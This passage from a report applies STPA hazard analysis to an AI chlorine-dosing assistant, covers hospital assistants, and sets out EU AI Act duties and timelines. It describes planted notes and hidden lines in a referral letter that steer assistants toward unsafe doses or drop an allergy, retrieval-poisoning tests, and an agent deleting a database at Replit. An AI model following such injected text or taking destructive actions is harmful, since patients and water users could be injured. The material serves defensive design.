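**Losses and hazards.** Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which here are people becoming ill and the town losing its water supply. They then list the hazards, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines as system states that lead to losses under worst-case conditions. For this plant, the hazards are adding more than 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre, adding less than 1 milligram per litre, and being unable to supply water. Analysts reverse each hazard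 to get a constraint on the whole system, such as "the plant must never add more than 3 milligrams per litre".

**Control structure.** The analysts next draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The assistant proposes a rate to the operator, the operator enters a rate into the control system, and the control system drives the pump. A flow meter and a chlorine analyser send feedback in the opposite direction. The assistant counts as a controller even though it can't operate the pump, because its proposals influence the operator.

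**Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. They then look for what could cause each unsafe action. The table shows this analysis for the proposed pump rate.

| Problem | Example | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A storm muddies the river, but the assistant proposes no change | The model provider has an outage | Operators keep a written dosing procedure and practise using it |
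| Too high | The assistant proposes 40 litres an hour instead of 13.3 | It retrieved a superseded manual | The index holds only current manuals; solution strength comes from a test of each delivery |
| Too low | The assistant proposes half the necessary dose | A planted note says the chlorine analyser reads low | Notes stay in a separate index and can't justify a dose change |
| Late | The proposal suits the water that arrived 40 minutes ago | Slow data export, a long run or a busy operator | Each proposal expires ten minutes after the readings behind it |
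| Too long | A temporary increase stays in force after the storm | Nobody set a time to review it | The control system sounds an alarm at a set review time |

The superseded manual is dangerous even though everything in it was once true. The correct pump rate is

pump rate = (dose × water flow) / solution strength

A dose of 2 milligrams per litre is 2 grams per cubic metre, so the plant needs 2,000 grams of chlorine an hour. The old manual assumes a solution with 50 grams of chlorine per litre, which gives 40 litres an hour. The plant now buys a solution with 150 grams per litre, so the right rate is 13.3 litres an hour. At 40 litres an hour, the water would receive 6 milligrams per litre, three times the intended dose. The assistant quoted the manual accurately and did the arithmetic correctly.

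The planted note could come from an attacker who took over a contractor's account or from a technician who misread the analyser. Like the forged Amendment 3, it contains no instruction for a filter to detect. The same constraint works whether the note is malicious or mistaken, so staff can apply it without first establishing intent.

The late answer was correct for the water at the time of the readings. Suppose the plant exports readings every 15 minutes, the assistant spends 5 minutes searching, and the operator is busy for another 20. The readings could then be 40 minutes old when the operator sees the answer, and the river may have changed. An expiry time prevents the operator from using an old proposal, but the plant also has to export data more often, or most proposals will expire before anyone reads them.

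### An independent limit on the dose

Most of these constraints could fail, so the plant also needs a limit that holds whatever the assistant proposes and the operator enters. A fixed maximum of 20 litres an hour looks sufficient, because at full flow it allows 3 milligrams per litre. But if demand halves at night, the same pump rate produces 6 milligrams per litre. The limit therefore has to follow the water flow:

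maximum pump rate = (3 × water flow) / 150

At 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the maximum is 20 litres an hour and the minimum, based on 1 milligram per litre, is about 6.7. If the operator enters 40, a separate controller rejects the change, keeps the pump at 13.3 and sounds an alarm.

That controller should have its own flow meter and no network connection that the assistant or its tools could use. Changing its settings should require two engineers at the plant. The controller resembles the payment limit in the supplier example, but it needs a minimum dose as well as a maximum, because blocking every dose would be dangerous.

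The limiter still assumes that the solution contains 150 grams of chlorine per litre. If a supplier delivered a stronger solution, the limit would be too high. A second chlorine analyser, separate from the one whose readings go to the assistant, can check the treated water. If its readings stay outside the safe range, the plant can close its outlet and supply the town from a storage tank. A tank holding 4,000 cubic metres would last four hours at full demand, giving staff time to find the fault. Switching off the dosing pump instead would also be hazardous, because the town would receive unchlorinated water.

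### Has anyone tested STPA on language-model agents?

Analysts have only recently applied STPA to systems that contain language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to a system whose language models call outside software. One control action it examines is data scientists modifying those models. It also reports that language models were effective at working through the checklist of unsafe actions.

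*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety analysis tool that uses a language model. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the on-call engineer. The hazards identified include unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved validation errors, and tampered system descriptions that steer the results. The last of these resembles the planted note at the water plant.

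These desk analyses show that STPA can identify plausible hazards in language-model systems, but they don't show that it prevents injuries. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar sites with and without STPA, and the six agencies cite no such comparison. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is, so it can't replace testing.

STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Reviewing the scenarios at ten minutes each would take about 53 hours. A language model can draft some of them, but engineers should decide which losses matter and which constraints are sufficient. If the same model both advised on doses and analysed the risks of that advice, it could repeat its mistakes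 in the analysis.

### Hospitals and medical devices

Hospitals also run operational technology (OT). A notice from the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) suggests using the OT guidance for building systems such as energy control, ventilation and life safety. An assistant that proposed ventilation settings for an operating theatre would need much the same analysis as the assistant at the water plant.

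A clinical assistant can contribute to an injury without calling any tool. Suppose it summarises a referral letter, and a line hidden in the letter leads it to omit the patient's penicillin allergy. Permission limits would not prevent this, because the assistant made no forbidden call. Neither FIDES nor Meta's Rule of Two covers this failure, yet misinformation may be the main hazard in a clinic. A safer design has the prescribing software check the patient's record for allergies instead of relying on the assistant's summary.

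Attack success rates from general question-answering tests can't be read as rates of patient harm. If an attacker plants false clinical advice, then

P(injury) = P(advice reaches the model) × P(model follows it) × P(clinician acts on it) × P(the action injures the patient)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. PoisonedRAG and the later reranker tests measured only the first two steps, on general questions, with no clinicians or patients involved. The last two depend on the drug, the patient and how carefully staff check the advice, so a hospital would need evidence from simulated or supervised clinical use. The live failures described earlier, such as the database deletion at Replit, don't fill this gap because they involved office and software systems.

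### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act is binding, unlike the agencies' guidance, and its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws in Annex I and requires a third-party assessment. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

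*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the recitals, which explain the law's aims, systems intended solely to assist users or optimise performance don't perform a safety function.

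A supplier might therefore describe the dosing assistant as user assistance, which would probably keep it out of the first half of the definition. The second half could still apply if a wrong proposal could make people ill. An independent dosing limit would weaken the case for applying the second half, though a regulator might not accept that the limit removes the danger. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also interprets the exemption for assistance as depending on whether a failure creates health or safety risks.

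The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft treats infrastructure AI as high-risk only if it meets several conditions at once, including being intended for use as a safety component. Until the classification is clearer, the plant would be prudent to plan for the high-risk duties.

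### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A water company that builds its own assistant is both. The table summarises the main duties in *Article 12* (logs), *Article 14* (oversight), *Article 15* (robustness and cybersecurity), *Article 26* (deployers), *Article 72* (monitoring) and *Article 73* (incidents), using the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

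| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Robustness | Make it resilient to errors and faults; state its accuracy in the instructions | Follow the instructions; ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
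| Cybersecurity | Protect against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | Use it as instructed, with suitable technical and organisational measures |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Monitor its operation; if it may present a risk, inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use |
| Serious incidents | Investigate, and report to the authority within a fixed time | Inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
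| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

The deployer has a duty to suspend a risky system, so it needs a fallback. The water plant can comply safely only if its operators can set doses without the assistant. The provider's stop control must also leave the plant in a safe state, because halting the pump along with the assistant could create the hazard the control is meant to prevent.

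Providers must help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the uneven division of responsibility for this problem between providers and deployers. Awareness may not be enough, since the players in Wauters's browser game expected threats and still missed many. For the plant, the independent dosing limit is a stronger protection than an on-screen warning.

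The AI Act's cybersecurity rule uses "data poisoning" to mean manipulation of training data, as ETSI's standard does. That term doesn't cover a note planted in the plant's document store, but the broader duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's outputs probably does. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A provider may also be able to rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Meeting that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them.

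Logs that meet the legal minimum may omit what investigators most need. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. At the plant, a useful log would also show whether the operator opened the manual page, checked another sensor or changed the proposed rate.

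Providers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first. Until they have told the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. For example, if a superseded manual contributed to an overdose, staff should preserve the document store before cleaning it.

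For AI systems that are medical devices or their safety components, reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so older compliance plans may give the wrong dates.

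| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for providers' monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to Annex III uses, including water supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to Annex I products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

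As of December 2026, the duties on oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and logs therefore don't yet apply, nor do the deployer duties in Article 26. For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The start date for incident reporting is less clear. The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, while the monitoring and reporting duties are in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the reporting duty as applying from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III and mostly don't apply yet, so the reporting duty seems likely to have little effect before December 2027. A provider should get legal advice before relying on that reading.

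Systems already in use get further relief. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A new language model inside the dosing assistant might count as a significant change, but a corrected manual in its index probably wouldn't. A private water company that installed the assistant in mid-2027 and didn't change its design could therefore run it for years without these duties. Unless other safety law required an independent dosing limit, installing one would be the company's choice.
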